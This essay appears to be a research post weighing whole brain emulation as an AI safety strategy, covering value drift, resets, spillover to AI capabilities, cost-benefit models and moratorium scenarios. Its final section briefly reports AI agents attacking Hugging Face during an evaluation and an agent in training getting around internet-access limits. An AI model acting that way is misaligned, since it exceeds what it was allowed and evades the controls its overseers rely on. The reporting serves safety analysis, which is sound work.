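Shulman described a way to prevent an emulation's values from drifting. Operators would save the emulation's state and test copies of it thoroughly, with psychological examinations, staged situations and direct observation of the software. They would then run copies of the approved state briefly, delete them before their values could change, and replace them with fresh ones. This way, any number of emulated workers could share the same stable motives.

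Resetting emulations to a saved state would probably keep their values stable, but the more a project relies on resets, the harder it is to achieve the 4,000 years of research. A researcher who is repeatedly reset cannot build up decades of understanding. She can leave notes for her successors, and operators can save a new state after she has learned something important, as Shulman suggested for long jobs. But each new state differs slightly from the one that was tested, so it needs testing again.

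Resetting also treats people as disposable. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, note that the most obvious way to avoid a conflict between controlling AI systems and treating them well is not to create systems that merit moral consideration. Supporters of emulation can't easily do this. At the Foresight Institute's 2023 workshop, the philosopher Robert Long presented emulations as an easy case, since their similarity to humans is a strong reason to regard them as conscious and deserving of moral concern. If that makes resets unacceptable, emulations lose their best protection against drift.

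Deliberate changes could alter values faster than experience would. People could improve emulations the way evolution improved brains, by trying variations. That would avoid the difficulty of redesigning the brain, which Salamon compared to badly organised computer code. Shulman imagined giving thousands or millions of copies different kinds of education, or altering their software to mimic drugs, surgery or genetic changes, and then keeping the most productive. He expected most of the software changes to leave the copies impaired or mentally ill. The copies that were kept would be good at their jobs but wouldn't have been selected for kindness, and Salamon warned that edited brains could quickly become inhuman.

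Competition would give people a reason to make such changes anyway. Shulman argued that in an open market, owners would keep making copies until an emulation's wages barely covered its hardware. A slightly more productive lineage could then drive the others out of existence by outbidding them for computers. Groups whose members accept deletion would have a large advantage, because they could constantly restart workers from their most productive moments. A country that banned this might fall behind one that allowed it. Shulman also pointed out that a group of interchangeable copies could accept losing 90% of its members in a nuclear war, because it could replace them afterwards.

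In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) explored how competition like this could end with complex and intelligent organisations still developing while the things people value gradually disappear. Shulman, summarising the danger, mentions the loss of happiness, conscious experience and humour.

Shulman replies that stable copies could also end the competition. Two rival governments, each staffed by copies of a trusted person, could form joint inspection teams to enforce a treaty on dangerous technology. The teams could be limited to short public messages and regularly reset to a saved state, so neither side would need to fear that inspectors were stealing its secrets. Several groups could extend the arrangement until they had a single system of global control. This lowers the risk from unrestrained competition but raises the risk that one authority with bad values takes over permanently.

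Much would then depend on who the first emulations were. Shulman recommended selecting and testing them carefully and cultivating good character. Scanning could make this difficult, because current methods destroy the brain. Healthy people who volunteered to be first might be unusually tolerant of risk, and those willing to experiment on copies of themselves might have more worrying traits. Scanning the preserved brains of people who had died would avoid some of this selection, although people who arrange to have their brains preserved are not typical either.

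The danger from competition and much of the benefit both depend on cheap, fast emulations. At Binder's prices, emulations would be too expensive for anyone to make billions of copies that undercut each other's wages, or to get thousands of years of extra research from them. An advocate who assumes a speed-up of 1,000 must also expect the market Shulman describes. Value drift therefore limits the case for emulation first to a world where a few careful groups control emulation from the start.

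### The uploading proposals

Interest in the argument revived in 2023, when rapid progress in AI led many people to expect AGI sooner. The Foresight Institute brought thirty researchers together to reconsider emulation as a source of software intelligence that is "human-aligned" because it comes directly from human brains. According to its report, the strategy can work only if AGI does not arrive extremely soon, a concerted effort can speed emulation up considerably, and the acceleration does not create other serious risks or ethical problems. This was still a discussion among interested specialists, and the workshop's prizes for promising projects were $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000.

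The most ambitious plan came from David Dalrymple (davidad), who thought it might produce human uploads (emulations) before 2040 if funding were unlimited. He discussed it later that year with Sandberg and the alignment researcher Lisa Thiergart in *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*. The dialogue's introduction presents uploading as an alternative to slowing AI down or making alignment researchers more productive. Society could instead upload the researchers and run them faster, and they might come with a better guarantee of alignment than a language model does.

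Dalrymple's plan would use light microscopes to image expanded brain tissue and label the proteins in neurons' membranes that turn chemical signals into electrical ones. He thought a wiring diagram that omitted these proteins would probably be inadequate. Researchers would test the method on organoids, small pieces of human brain tissue grown in a laboratory. They could record a living organoid's activity, then slice and scan it, and check whether a model built from the scan reproduced the recording.

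He also estimated the cost of the microscopes. The human central nervous system has a volume of about 1,400 cubic centimetres, which becomes 1.9 cubic metres after an elevenfold expansion in each direction. At current speeds, imaging that volume in ten years would take about 600,000 microscopes, which would cost $120 billion at $200,000 each. If X-ray imaging became ten times faster, it might need only $3 billion of equipment, but it cannot distinguish many kinds of protein.

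Other estimates differ widely. At the 2023 workshop, Robert McIntyre of the brain preservation company Nectome suggested that a scan of every synapse could take a year and cost less than $100 million. Binder's 2026 estimate for an optimised system is about $4 billion, assuming engineers can combine a faster microscope with the best available tissue preparation. The cost of scanning might therefore be a smaller obstacle than it seemed in 2023.

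The dialogue contributes most to the safety case by explaining why an emulation might deserve more trust than an imitation. Someone could build an imitation by training a large AI model to predict recorded brain activity, much as language models predict text. Thiergart worried, and Dalrymple agreed, that such a model might match a human's inputs and outputs while working differently inside, and then behave unpredictably in situations outside its training. An emulation would calculate its behaviour by simulating the brain's parts, so in a new situation it would run the same process as the original brain instead of extrapolating from past examples.

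This is a good reason to prefer a faithful emulation to an AI trained to act like a person. It is a weaker defence of the actual plan, because Dalrymple would use machine learning to work out how scanned structures translate into the equations that govern their activity. Errors in that translation could bring back some of the guesswork. Another participant asked whether the result would be human or only "humanish", looking similar but working differently, and proposed checking whether its responses had the same causes as a biological brain's.

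The Foresight Institute invited 60 experts to a second workshop, held in Berkeley in May 2024, to consider a wider range of approaches: detailed emulations, cheaper low-fidelity versions, brain-computer interfaces, and AI designed around human traits such as empathy. Supporters of low-fidelity methods argued that they would be faster and more cost-effective, which matters if AGI is close. But Dalrymple's reason for trust applies only to a system that reproduces the brain's causes of behaviour. A low-fidelity emulation could still be useful for alignment research, but it would need separate evidence of safety.

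### Whether the copy would be sane

Binder's main objection to trusting emulations concerns the slow synaptic changes that underlie learning. If the functional model gets these slightly wrong, he expects the emulation to stay coherent but diverge from the original person, as someone might after taking a drug for a long time. He thinks it quite possible that uploading would produce someone who is "effectively drunk or insane".

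His evidence comes from biology. Common antidepressants change how people process emotions, and benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, impair memory formation. Changing a single amino acid in one enzyme measurably affects how people think. Yet patients who lose large amounts of brain tissue can often still think and speak. The fast processes that produce speech and reasoning seem robust, while the slower ones that shape personality seem sensitive to small molecular changes. An emulation could therefore converse normally on its first day but become a different person over the following year.

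None of this evidence comes from an emulation, and it can't show how large the errors would be, but it does show that normal behavior over a short period is a poor test of an emulation. An emulation with fixed synapses might keep its values, but it could not form the new memories it would need to spend twenty years on a research problem.

Supporters have a partial answer, which is that an emulated person, unlike a de novo AI, can be compared with an original. Friends and colleagues would know whether she had become reckless or cruel, and operators could stop the program, correct the model and start again from the scan. This should catch gross errors. Slow changes are harder to catch, because checking a year of behaviour takes a subjective year, and after a year in such strange surroundings nobody could say what the original would have become. Finding faults this way would also mean creating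 a series of damaged people.

Binder goes further and questions whether even a perfect emulation would be more trustworthy than AI. He argues that researchers can see much more of what happens inside language models than inside people, and that by the time emulations exist, developers will have put far more effort into aligning and testing AI. He also doubts that a normal person would stay trustworthy in circumstances as extreme as an emulation's. His argument about visibility is weaker, because an emulation is also software and its operators could read the state of every synapse. They might not understand what they read, but the same is true of much of what happens inside a language model. His doubt about extreme circumstances is harder to answer, because evidence of a person's character comes from ordinary life.

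Not every opponent of emulation research shares these doubts. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* grants that a true emulation would be very helpful and might prevent AGI from killing everyone. It objects instead to the spillover from partial progress, which the next section examines. It is still reasonable to believe that a faithful copy of a decent person would be safer than an AI with unknown goals, but there is much less support for the belief that early emulations would be faithful enough.

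Some supporters hope to gradually enhance an emulation until it becomes a superintelligence with human values. Binder considers this a poor bet, because making someone much smarter is a far larger change than giving them a drug. The plan would also require everyone else to stop improving de novo AI while this happened, which he thinks unlikely without a global moratorium. But a world that could maintain a moratorium would already have achieved much of the coordination that Salamon hoped emulations would make easier. Emulations could still help such a world with the technical research it had to finish before the moratorium ended.

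## The case that emulation research speeds dangerous AI

Emulation research could make the world more dangerous even if a finished emulation were safe, because AI developers could use what the researchers learn. Shulman raised this possibility in 2010 and credited it to people such as Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind. The scanning and neuroscience needed for emulation might make powerful AI possible well before anyone ran an emulation. In that case, Shulman wrote, faster scanning would mainly lead to earlier AI with more brain-like designs.

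Bostrom also expected spillover, and he disliked that change in design because people who built an AI by copying parts of the brain might succeed without really understanding what they had built. In his 2014 article for The Conversation, he compared this to copying a classmate's exam answers, which takes less understanding than working them out.

The critic who granted that a true emulation might prevent AGI from killing everyone has developed this worry into an argument with four premises: emulation requires knowledge of how the brain computes, part of that knowledge is enough to improve AI, researchers will have that part before they have a full emulation, and AI developers will use it.

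### Copying a brain without understanding it

Sandberg and Bostrom hoped that a team could copy a brain without understanding how intelligence works. Such a team might have little to teach AI developers. The critic agrees that this is possible in principle. A team could emulate a person without learning anything general about thought if it had a scanner that recorded every atom in the brain and a computer that could simulate them all.

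No real project could work that way. It would have to build simplified models of neurons, test them by emulating small pieces of brain, and use machine learning to fill gaps in the data. Each shortcut produces something an AI developer could reuse. A team that could copy a whole brain could probably have copied a piece of cortex some time earlier.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, made a similar point in *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* (2023). He wrote that people worried about AI had usually considered emulation before AGI desirable but unrealistic, partly because researchers attempting it would necessarily come to understand the brain. In a later discussion, he compared copying the brain without understanding it to simulating Pong, a 1972 video game, one transistor at a time, which he said the fastest modern computer can't do in real time.

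The Pong comparison probably supports too strong a conclusion, because an emulation would model neurons and synapses, and Binder's hardware estimate suggests that tens of thousands of today's chips could run one. The need for a functional model is a better reason to accept the premise, because building one requires discovering the rules by which synapses change, and those rules are part of how the brain computes.

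The premise is weaker for scanning itself, so the order of research may matter. *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* concludes that the risk probably depends on what research comes before emulation, and that it may be safer to scan brains before anyone fully understands them.

### Why part of the knowledge could be enough

The critic defines a partial emulation as any software that captures some of what makes human brains powerful, even if it cannot speak, think or learn. A model that accurately predicted a single neuron's behaviour over a long period would count.

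AI developers could use such fragments because they don't need to reproduce a person. Bostrom pointed out that scientists already know some of the brain's general principles: it is a neural network, it learns from reward, and it processes perceptions in a hierarchy. He thought a few more might be enough for someone to build a brain-inspired AI.

*Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain* adds that the brain probably does some useful things in ways that nobody will ever untangle in practice. Its example is electronic circuits that Adrian Thompson produced by artificial evolution in the 1990s. An AI developer who finds something similar in the brain can write a different program for the same job, but someone emulating a particular person has to reproduce it.

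The danger is greatest if the brain's learning ability comes from something simple and repeated. Byrnes thinks the cortex, the outer layer of the brain, runs one large and fairly uniform learning algorithm. If so, anyone who worked out the algorithm from a small area could run it at a much larger scale. The critic imagines developers taking the cortex of an emulated mouse, multiplying its size and training the result like any other AI.

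Defenders of emulation have replied that an emulated mouse would never become a superintelligence, and that even an AI developed from a chimpanzee's brain would probably treat us better than one developed from a language model. Critics worry that other people would build on the emulated mouse and train it to perform well, which could easily remove whatever made the animal's motives familiar. But critics have not shown that an enlarged model of cortex would outperform the neural networks that developers already use.

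Another reply is that AI companies are improving their systems so quickly that they don't need to learn from the brain. This reply is weaker for people who want emulations because they could do things that AI can't. If human brains have such abilities, an emulation project will eventually reproduce them in a computer, probably piece by piece. The reply works better for people who value emulations only for their trustworthiness.

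A computer can also have an ability without anyone fully understanding how it works, as language models show. The critic answers that developers wouldn't need to understand it, because they could use a piece of emulated brain as a component and train the rest of the system to work with it.

### What an unfinished project leaves behind

The critic claims that solving between 5% and 95% of the problems on the way to emulation would be quite bad, and that most projects that make progress will end in this range. The percentages are illustrative, since nobody has a scale for measuring progress towards emulation.

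A long middle period seems likely because some parts of the brain are much harder to study than others. Researchers can directly record electrical signals, which last milliseconds, but changes in gene activity unfold over hours inside cells that researchers usually have to destroy to examine. So models of the brain will probably become useful one part at a time. The exception would be a project that spent nearly all its time building a scanner and then collected all its data at once, which the critic thinks is very unlikely.

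Let q be the chance that a project which makes serious progress goes on to produce a full emulation. Let B be the benefit if it does, and H the harm if it stops partway. The project is worthwhile only if:

q × B > (1 − q) × H, or B / H > (1 − q) / q

If q is 5%, the benefit has to be more than 19 times the harm. The critic gives good reasons to think q is small, but much less evidence about H. The benefit of preventing human extinction could easily be more than 19 times the harm of getting AGI a week sooner. If the partial results brought AGI forward by five years, the project would be much harder to defend.

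Emulation researchers could try to limit the harm by leaving out the rules for slow synaptic change, but the critic doubts that an emulation without them would be much more useful than a current language model. They could also work in secret until they had finished, but the project would then have to keep hundreds of discoveries from leaking for many years, without help from outside scientists.

Filling the gaps with machine learning would speed up the project, but the critic thinks it would also increase the spillover. Zanichelli and colleagues propose training models on small animals, in which researchers can measure both the structure of neurons and their activity, then using the models to infer function in larger brains. Some recent models of fruit fly circuits already get part of their settings from training on a task. Training a system to be useful is easier than making it work as a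 human brain does. A team that used training to fill the gaps would have developed a method that other developers could copy to turn a partial emulation into a more capable and less human AI.

### Whether AI developers would use it

The critic's main evidence that developers want this knowledge is Flourish, a company that the critic says has $500 million in funding. One of its neuroscientists has said that the company wants to collect brain data to support "the discovery of the core algorithm". Because such a company exists, it is hard to argue that useful findings would go unread in neuroscience journals.

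The argument does not show that the findings would improve AI. The critic accepts that few ideas seem to have passed from neuroscience to AI so far, and attributes this to neuroscience's limited progress. That may be true, but it means the historical record can't count against the argument. Binder treats the same record as evidence that spillover is small.

In an appendix to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, Binder estimates how much a $100 million emulation programme would speed up AI. He multiplies two fractions, the first of which is the share of AI progress that comes from neuroscience. To estimate that share, he sorts the major innovations in deep learning by how much they owed to the study of brains. On a generous count, he credits neuroscience with 20% of progress over the field's whole history, about 5% over the past 15 years and almost nothing over the past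 five. Even the well-known examples are doubtful. Temporal-difference learning, a method for learning to predict rewards, came from behavioural psychology and mathematics, and neuroscientists found the matching dopamine signals nearly a decade later.

Binder also compares annual spending, which is $2 billion to $4 billion for relevant neuroscience and $100 billion to $200 billion for AI research and development. This suggests a share of about 2%. The comparison is weaker evidence, because companies often leave basic research to universities even when it matters to them. Binder considers that objection but thinks the companies would have to be making an implausibly large mistake. He settles on an average of 3%, though he thinks the most likely value is zero.

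The second fraction is the programme's share of the neuroscience that matters to AI. For this step Binder puts spending on such research at $1 billion to $2 billion a year, so $100 million is about 7% of one year's total. Multiplying the two gives:

0.03 × 0.07 = 0.0021 years, or about 0.8 days

Binder labels this figure as days per year of AI timeline, but his derivation implies that it is the total number of days. If AGI is further away, neuroscience has more AI progress to contribute to, but the programme is a smaller share of all the neuroscience done in the meantime. These effects cancel, so a single $100 million programme would bring AGI forward by about 0.8 days whether AGI was five or twenty years away. Binder's low and high estimates for the single programme are 0.2 and 4 days. Spending $100 million every year would bring AGI forward by about 0.8 days for each year of spending.

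He calls the effect negligible, but he also expects the same programme to reduce existential risk by only 0.03 basis points. If getting AGI a year earlier raised the risk by 0.14 percentage points, getting it 0.8 days earlier would cancel that benefit. Many people who worry about AI would say that losing a year of preparation raises the risk by more than 0.14 percentage points.

The estimate is rough. Binder notes that the appendices are less polished than the main text and that Claude, an AI model, wrote most of them.

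### The chance of a large discovery

Neuroscience might contribute almost nothing to AI for decades and then supply one idea that changes the field. Binder allows for this by supposing a 20% chance per decade that brain research reveals something fundamental that current AI lacks, and that the discovery brings AGI forward by five years. The expected acceleration is 0.2 × 5, or one year per decade, so he uses 10% as the high value for the first fraction. With the second fraction still at 7%, the programme brings AGI forward by:

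0.10 × 0.07 = 0.007 years, or about 2.6 days

The expected loss of 2.6 days assumes about a 1-in-700 chance that the programme brings AGI forward by five years, and that it otherwise has no effect. Suddenly losing five years could leave safety researchers and governments badly unprepared, so the harm might be greater than the average suggests.

An average of past progress can easily miss a breakthrough of this kind. If the chance of one were 20% per decade, we would still probably see none in 15 years (the probability is 0.8^1.5, or about 72%). Binder's separate allowance for breakthroughs handles this problem better than the historical count does, but both of its numbers are guesses.

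The second fraction may be more of a problem because it treats every dollar of relevant neuroscience as equally likely to produce the discovery. Part of an emulation programme would directly study how neurons learn. If emulation research were ten times as likely per dollar to produce the discovery, the expected acceleration would be about 26 days. A programme that only built better microscopes might be far less likely to produce it than the average neuroscience laboratory.

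Binder and the critic could both be right about the programmes they have in mind. A $100 million programme would probably fall far short of a human emulation, so it would have few dangerous results to leak. A programme large enough to finish would have to pass through all the stages the critic fears. Scaling up Binder's 0.8 days in proportion to the budget would be a poor way to estimate the larger programme's spillover, because the most useful discoveries might come only in the later stages.

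### Mapping drives instead of learning

Byrnes thinks the harm depends on which part of the brain researchers study. He wants to speed up connectomics, the mapping of connections between neurons, but hopes nobody reverse-engineers the cortex soon. A map of the whole brain would help researchers most in understanding the deeper regions that produce innate drives such as hunger, loneliness and perhaps compassion.

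Byrnes says that these regions contain a few thousand distinct groups of neurons, and that scientists carefully characterise about ten more each year. At that rate the work would take centuries. A map could show which groups most deserve study, but it wouldn't label the ones responsible for kindness, so researchers would still need a theory of what to look for.

Byrnes expects knowledge of humans' innate drives to help alignment because a developer has to choose what an AI system's training rewards. If these drives enable humans to be good to one another, understanding them might help developers build an AI with similar motives. Developers don't need this knowledge to make AI more capable, so they have little reason to look for it. He contrasts it with research that both safety and capable AI require, which someone is bound to publish before AGI anyway.

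Marblestone and Payne propose research along these lines in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*. Existing projects have mapped cubic millimetres of cortex, but these samples leave out the structures most relevant to reward, self-control and social behaviour. Marblestone and Payne argue that without a map of those structures, alignment researchers have to work by trial and error, for instance by training language models on whether people approve of the models' answers.

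Marblestone and Payne want technology that can map entire mammalian brains, including the cortex. Byrnes replies that a full map of the cortex would add little to what smaller studies have already measured, because the same patterns recur throughout it and thousands of papers describe them. He also thinks that what an animal has learned matters less to AI developers than how it works out something new, which a snapshot of its connections wouldn't easily reveal. The critic is less sure, because human cortex may differ from mouse cortex in ways that matter, and publishing a full map would probably make partial emulations easier to build.

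In their discussion, the two agreed that a project aimed at complete human emulations would do harm. They disagreed about connectomics mainly because they had different views on what to do while AGI is still some way off. The critic wants above all to delay AGI, and doubts that anyone can yet tell which research will help alignment. Funders have often accepted a small acceleration of AI in return for a promised gain in safety, and the critic thinks the results have been bad enough to justify a strong presumption against any new proposal of this kind.

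Byrnes thinks funders should examine each proposal and demand a large safety benefit in return for any risk of speeding up AI. He considers a very long delay in AI unlikely, because it would mean stopping basic research around the world. Even a basic map of the human brain might not be ready until 2040 or 2050, so he wants to start now. In a made-up example from the exchange, giving up two years of a thirty-year pause for an extra 0.1% chance of solving alignment doesn't look worthwhile. But Byrnes puts the chance that AGI is more than twenty years away below 50%, so he thinks there is much less delay to lose.

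Byrnes has the stronger argument on method, since a rule against research with any possible spillover would also stop most alignment research. But his project still depends on the untested assumption that knowing how the brain produces compassion would let an engineer produce it in a very different kind of machine.

### Probes that might favour emulation

Eth looked for a technology that would help emulation more than brain-inspired AI by comparing what each route needs. De novo AI needs computer hardware and AI research. Brain-inspired AI needs hardware and a conceptual understanding of the brain. Emulation needs hardware and detailed knowledge of the brain. Eth argued that it also needs nanoscale neural probes, which are tiny devices that could record activity inside living brain cells.

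His case for the probes is that much of the brain's computation happens within cells. Neurons use about ten common neurotransmitters and some 200 rarer signalling chemicals, and they also affect one another through local electric fields. Electron microscopes show structure but destroy the tissue, while scanners such as MRI can't capture enough detail. Designers of brain-inspired AI could do without most of this information, because they could replace whatever they didn't understand with their own algorithms.

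Eth accepted that the probes would also help brain-inspired AI overtake de novo AI. He thought they could still make brain-inspired AI less likely to come first, because its race with emulation was probably closer than its race with de novo AI. Suppose the probes bring emulation forward by Δt years relative to brain-inspired AI, and bring brain-inspired AI forward by the same amount relative to de novo AI. Then:

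Δp_B ≈ (f_BD − f_EB) × Δt

where f_EB is the probability, per year of lag, that emulation and brain-inspired AI are nearly tied for first place, and f_BD is the same for brain-inspired and de novo AI. With invented values of 0.03 for f_EB, 0.01 for f_BD and two years for Δt, the probability that brain-inspired AI comes first falls by four percentage points.

This argument was stronger in 2017 than it is now. De novo AI has attracted so much money that emulation and brain-inspired AI would probably both arrive after it, which makes f_EB very small. Knowledge of the brain is also likely to be used to improve existing AI models, a possibility that Eth's comparison of separate routes leaves out.

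The probes may not be essential to emulation either. Sandberg and Bostrom thought destructive scans combined with laboratory experiments on neurons could supply the necessary detail. If they were right, emulation would gain less from the probes than Eth expected. Probes that recorded living cortex in fine detail would also collect data that could help researchers discover its learning algorithm.

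### What each side would fund

The critic would not fund a project to emulate a human or any other work that made the brain's algorithms much easier to copy. The critic would still accept general neuroscience and research on raising human intelligence biologically. If another group had already discovered the brain's powerful algorithms but had not yet turned them into a dangerous AI, the critic would reconsider a rapid emulation project, because it would then reveal little new about those algorithms.

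Byrnes would fund whole-brain connectomics and detailed studies of the regions behind innate drives, but not research on the cortex's learning algorithm. Some supporters of emulation would instead improve brain scanning tools, which seem less useful to AI developers, and hold back on better models of neurons. This fits the suggestion that it is safer to scan brains before understanding them. Eth would fund nanoscale probes.

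All of these plans delay the work that emulation most needs. Binder thinks the most valuable early investment would be a serious attempt to learn how synapses change over hours and days, although he considers it the least likely to succeed. By the critic's reasoning, it would also be among the most dangerous to fund, because those changes are how the brain learns. A funder who avoids it can still pay for microscopes and maps, but these are unlikely to bring a working emulation much closer. The spillover argument does not apply to work on who should be scanned first or what legal rights an emulation should have, because that work would give AI developers no information about how the brain learns.

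## The case for putting most effort into AGI, with or without a small share for emulation

Emulations can't make the arrival of AGI safer if they come after it, so anyone who expects AGI first has a reason to put nearly all safety effort into AGI. The first dangerous machines would be AI systems, and by the time anyone runs an emulation, people may already have learned to control those systems or failed to. Whether the emulation is kind or sane would then matter much less.

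Binder has developed this view in the most detail, and his appears to be the only published estimate of how much risk a given sum spent on emulation would remove. He posted it in April 2026 as djbinder. That account's profile and *Damon Binder (Strategy and Forecasting)* both describe a physicist who moved from the Future of Humanity Institute to biosecurity research at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. He also leads research on which physical technologies AI will make possible, and in what order, and he expects AGI to help produce emulation.

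### What emulations could add after AGI

Even with AGI doing most of the research, Binder expects delays because cells need time to grow and brain tissue needs weeks of chemical treatment. He allows 3 to 12 months to work out the functional model, 2 to 4 months to test the method on a mouse, and 2 to 4 months to scan a human. Most of these steps must happen in sequence, and he uses 12 months as a round figure for the total.

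AI would keep improving during that time, so an emulation would have to offer something that neither the latest AI nor a biological person using that AI could provide. Binder is not convinced by two suggested advantages: that an emulation's abilities would be known and limited, and that the public would trust it more than an AI. He thinks engineers could build a system with limited abilities more easily than get one by copying a brain. A body that oversees AI would also gain little legitimacy from adding expensive emulations when it could appoint biological people with AI tools.

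One proposal is to study an emulation as a working example of human values and use the findings to align AI. This might take only a few emulations, so their high running costs would matter less. Binder replies that language models trained on human writing already contain a rich model of human values, and that researchers can interview living people and run experiments with them without killing anyone, as a destructive brain scan would. If people's values differ a lot, one emulation would not represent humanity, and more people would have to be scanned.

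His reply works well for the values people hold now, but less well for the values they would reach after decades of careful thought, which no interview can reveal. But Binder points out that long reflection is the hardest thing to emulate, speed up and check. The results would probably also come too late to inform the decisions that shape the arrival of AGI.

He concludes that emulations would be irrelevant if AI development continued freely. The best case he can find for funding them depends on the world recognising the danger of more capable AI and agreeing to a global moratorium on developing it. The moratorium would have to last long enough for people to build and use emulations.

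### Arriving before the moratorium collapses

Even under a moratorium, speeding up emulation research helps only if the moratorium would collapse after emulations arrive on the faster schedule but before they would have arrived otherwise. A stable moratorium would give emulations time to arrive without the speedup, and one that collapsed within weeks would end before they arrived even with it.

Let h be the chance per month that a moratorium still in force collapses, T the number of months it takes to build emulations, and Δ the number of months that earlier spending saves. If h stays constant, the moratorium survives for t months with probability exp(−ht), where exp(x) means e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. The chance that emulations arrive in time is exp(−hT) without the spending and exp(−h(T − Δ)) with it. The gain V is the difference:

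V = exp(−h(T − Δ)) − exp(−hT) ≈ hΔ × exp(−hT)

The approximation is good when hΔ is small. To find the value of h that makes the spending most useful, we differentiate:

dV/dh = Δ × exp(−hT) × (1 − hT)

This is zero when h = 1/T, so spending helps most if the moratorium's expected length equals the time needed to build emulations. Putting that value back into the formula gives the largest possible gain:

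V* = Δ / (eT) = 0.3 / (2.718 × 12) ≈ 0.9%

Binder estimates that $100 million would save 0.3 months. He doubts that the timing would work out well enough for a gain of 0.9%, so he uses 0.3%. His formula gives a gain of 0.3% if the moratorium's expected length is either about three and a half months or about seven years. Any length in between gives a larger gain, so his choice looks slightly pessimistic.

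Some pessimism is justified, though, because the formula counts emulations as successful even if they arrive a day before the moratorium ends, too late to do anything. If they needed two years to do useful work, the moratorium would have to last 36 months instead of 12, and even the largest possible gain would be about 0.3%.

### What $100 million would buy

To get the figure of 0.3 months, Binder first guesses how much all spending on emulation before AGI would shorten the work that remains afterwards. He then credits an extra $100 million with its share of the time saved.

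| Time until AGI | Other spending on emulation before AGI | Share from an extra $100 million | Months saved by the whole field | Months saved by the extra $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $100 million | 50% | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 5 years | $250 million | 30% | 1 | 0.3 |
| 10 years | $600 million | 15% | 2 | 0.3 |
| 20 years | $3 billion | 3% | 3 | 0.1 |

Binder thinks twenty years of research would save only three months because the functional model will be the main bottleneck after AGI, and he doubts people can make much progress on it without near-AGI help. AGI would also quickly overtake most of what they had learned. A complete wiring diagram of a mouse brain, for example, would help only if the scan happened to record the right molecules.

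The rest of the calculation concerns how likely the favourable world is and how much emulations would help in it. Binder gives a 10% chance that copies of trusted people would offer a safety benefit that nothing cheaper could provide. If they would, he gives a further 10% chance that the world could sustain a moratorium. In such a world, he assumes that getting emulations before the moratorium collapsed would lower existential risk by 1,000 basis points, or 10 percentage points. The benefit of $100 million is then:

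0.003 × 0.10 × 0.10 × 1,000 = 0.03 basis points

That is 0.3 basis points per billion dollars. Binder also gives estimates for a smaller and a larger programme. The months saved and average returns in the table below are his, and the other columns follow by arithmetic.

| Total spending | Months saved | Basis points of risk removed | Average return per $1 billion | Return per $1 billion on the money added at this step |
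|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 0.15 | 0.015 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| $100 million | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.3 | 0.17 |
| $1 billion | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

Binder thinks $10 million might be worth spending but $1 billion would be far from worth it. He does not state the return he requires, but it is presumably between 0.3 and 1.5, since he calls emulation research probably not cost-effective based on the $100 million figure.

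### How little AGI safety would have to achieve

A reduction of 0.03 basis points is three chances in a million. If AI carried a 30% risk of catastrophe, as in the invented model, $100 million of AGI safety work would need to remove only one part in 100,000 of that risk to do better than emulation.

At $200 an hour, Binder's rate for a senior professional, $100 million would employ fifty people full time for five years. It is hard to believe that fifty capable people working on tests and safeguards for AI would achieve less than one part in 100,000. They might achieve less if their work also helped companies build AGI sooner, or if the companies would have done the same work anyway. Even if Binder underestimated the value of emulation tenfold, the comparison would probably still favour AGI safety.

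The moratorium that emulation's value depends on would also benefit AGI safety. Alignment researchers would have the same extra months and could use them immediately, without waiting for a completed brain scan.

### Weak points in the estimate

Binder calls his framework "deliberately very stylized", and several of its numbers are guesses based on little evidence, including the 1,000 basis points, which he says are very poorly constrained.

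The saving of 0.3 months is also open to challenge because it assumes that little of the work on the functional model can be done in advance, and Binder's own appendix suggests otherwise. To learn how synapses change, researchers could grow neurons in dishes, stimulate them and then examine their molecules. He estimates that a million such measurements would cost about $100 million and might be enough if each type of neuron follows its own rules. If a $100 million programme had just a 5% chance of succeeding and saving six months, that possibility alone would give an expected saving of 0.3 months.

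Binder also thinks the number of measurements could be 100 million or more, costing at least $5 billion, and neurons in a dish may not behave as they do in a brain. These results are also the ones that critics worried about spillover would least want AI developers to have.

His scenario assumes that the moratorium begins after AGI and that emulation researchers are free to use it. A government frightened enough to stop AI development might not allow that. It might also restrict large computing clusters, and each emulation would need tens of thousands of AI chips.

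Alternatively, the moratorium could begin before AGI exists. Building emulations would then take decades, but early research would keep its value because no AGI would redo it. Suppose the work took 240 months, and an extra $100 million made up 3% of all spending on it and shortened it by the same 3%. The saving would be about seven months, and the largest possible gain would be about 1.1%, slightly above Binder's 0.9%. But a gain that large would require a moratorium with an expected length of twenty years.

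Finally, Binder counts benefits from emulation only in the moratorium scenario and ignores the other 99% of the probability. An average benefit of 0.03 basis points across those other futures would double his result. That benefit could come from research that falls well short of an emulation. For example, the same neuroscience might produce better brain-computer interfaces, which might help people work with AI or supervise it. Binder also deliberately leaves out the longer term, when emulations might help humanity decide what to do after the immediate danger has passed.

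His estimate of the benefit doesn't subtract anything for spillover, which could cancel the benefit even if it brought AGI forward by less than a day.

### Whether the events of 2026 make a moratorium likelier

Since Binder published his estimate, AI companies have interrupted their work several times. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security evaluation. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026) that OpenAI had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. In September, an agent in training got around limits on its internet access, and OpenAI then paused training much more broadly, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026).

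People inside the industry have also asked for a slower pace. About 1,337 AI employees asked the United States to help them pace AI progress, in a statement reported by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the speed of progress, and global cooperation. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that the frontier needed pacing, according to the news agency ANI.

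The US government has not adopted this goal. President Trump promised not to hold AI back, the Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (September 2026). That month he and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The United States and China also agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold further talks, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). Such talks could be a first step towards a moratorium, but neither country has committed to one.

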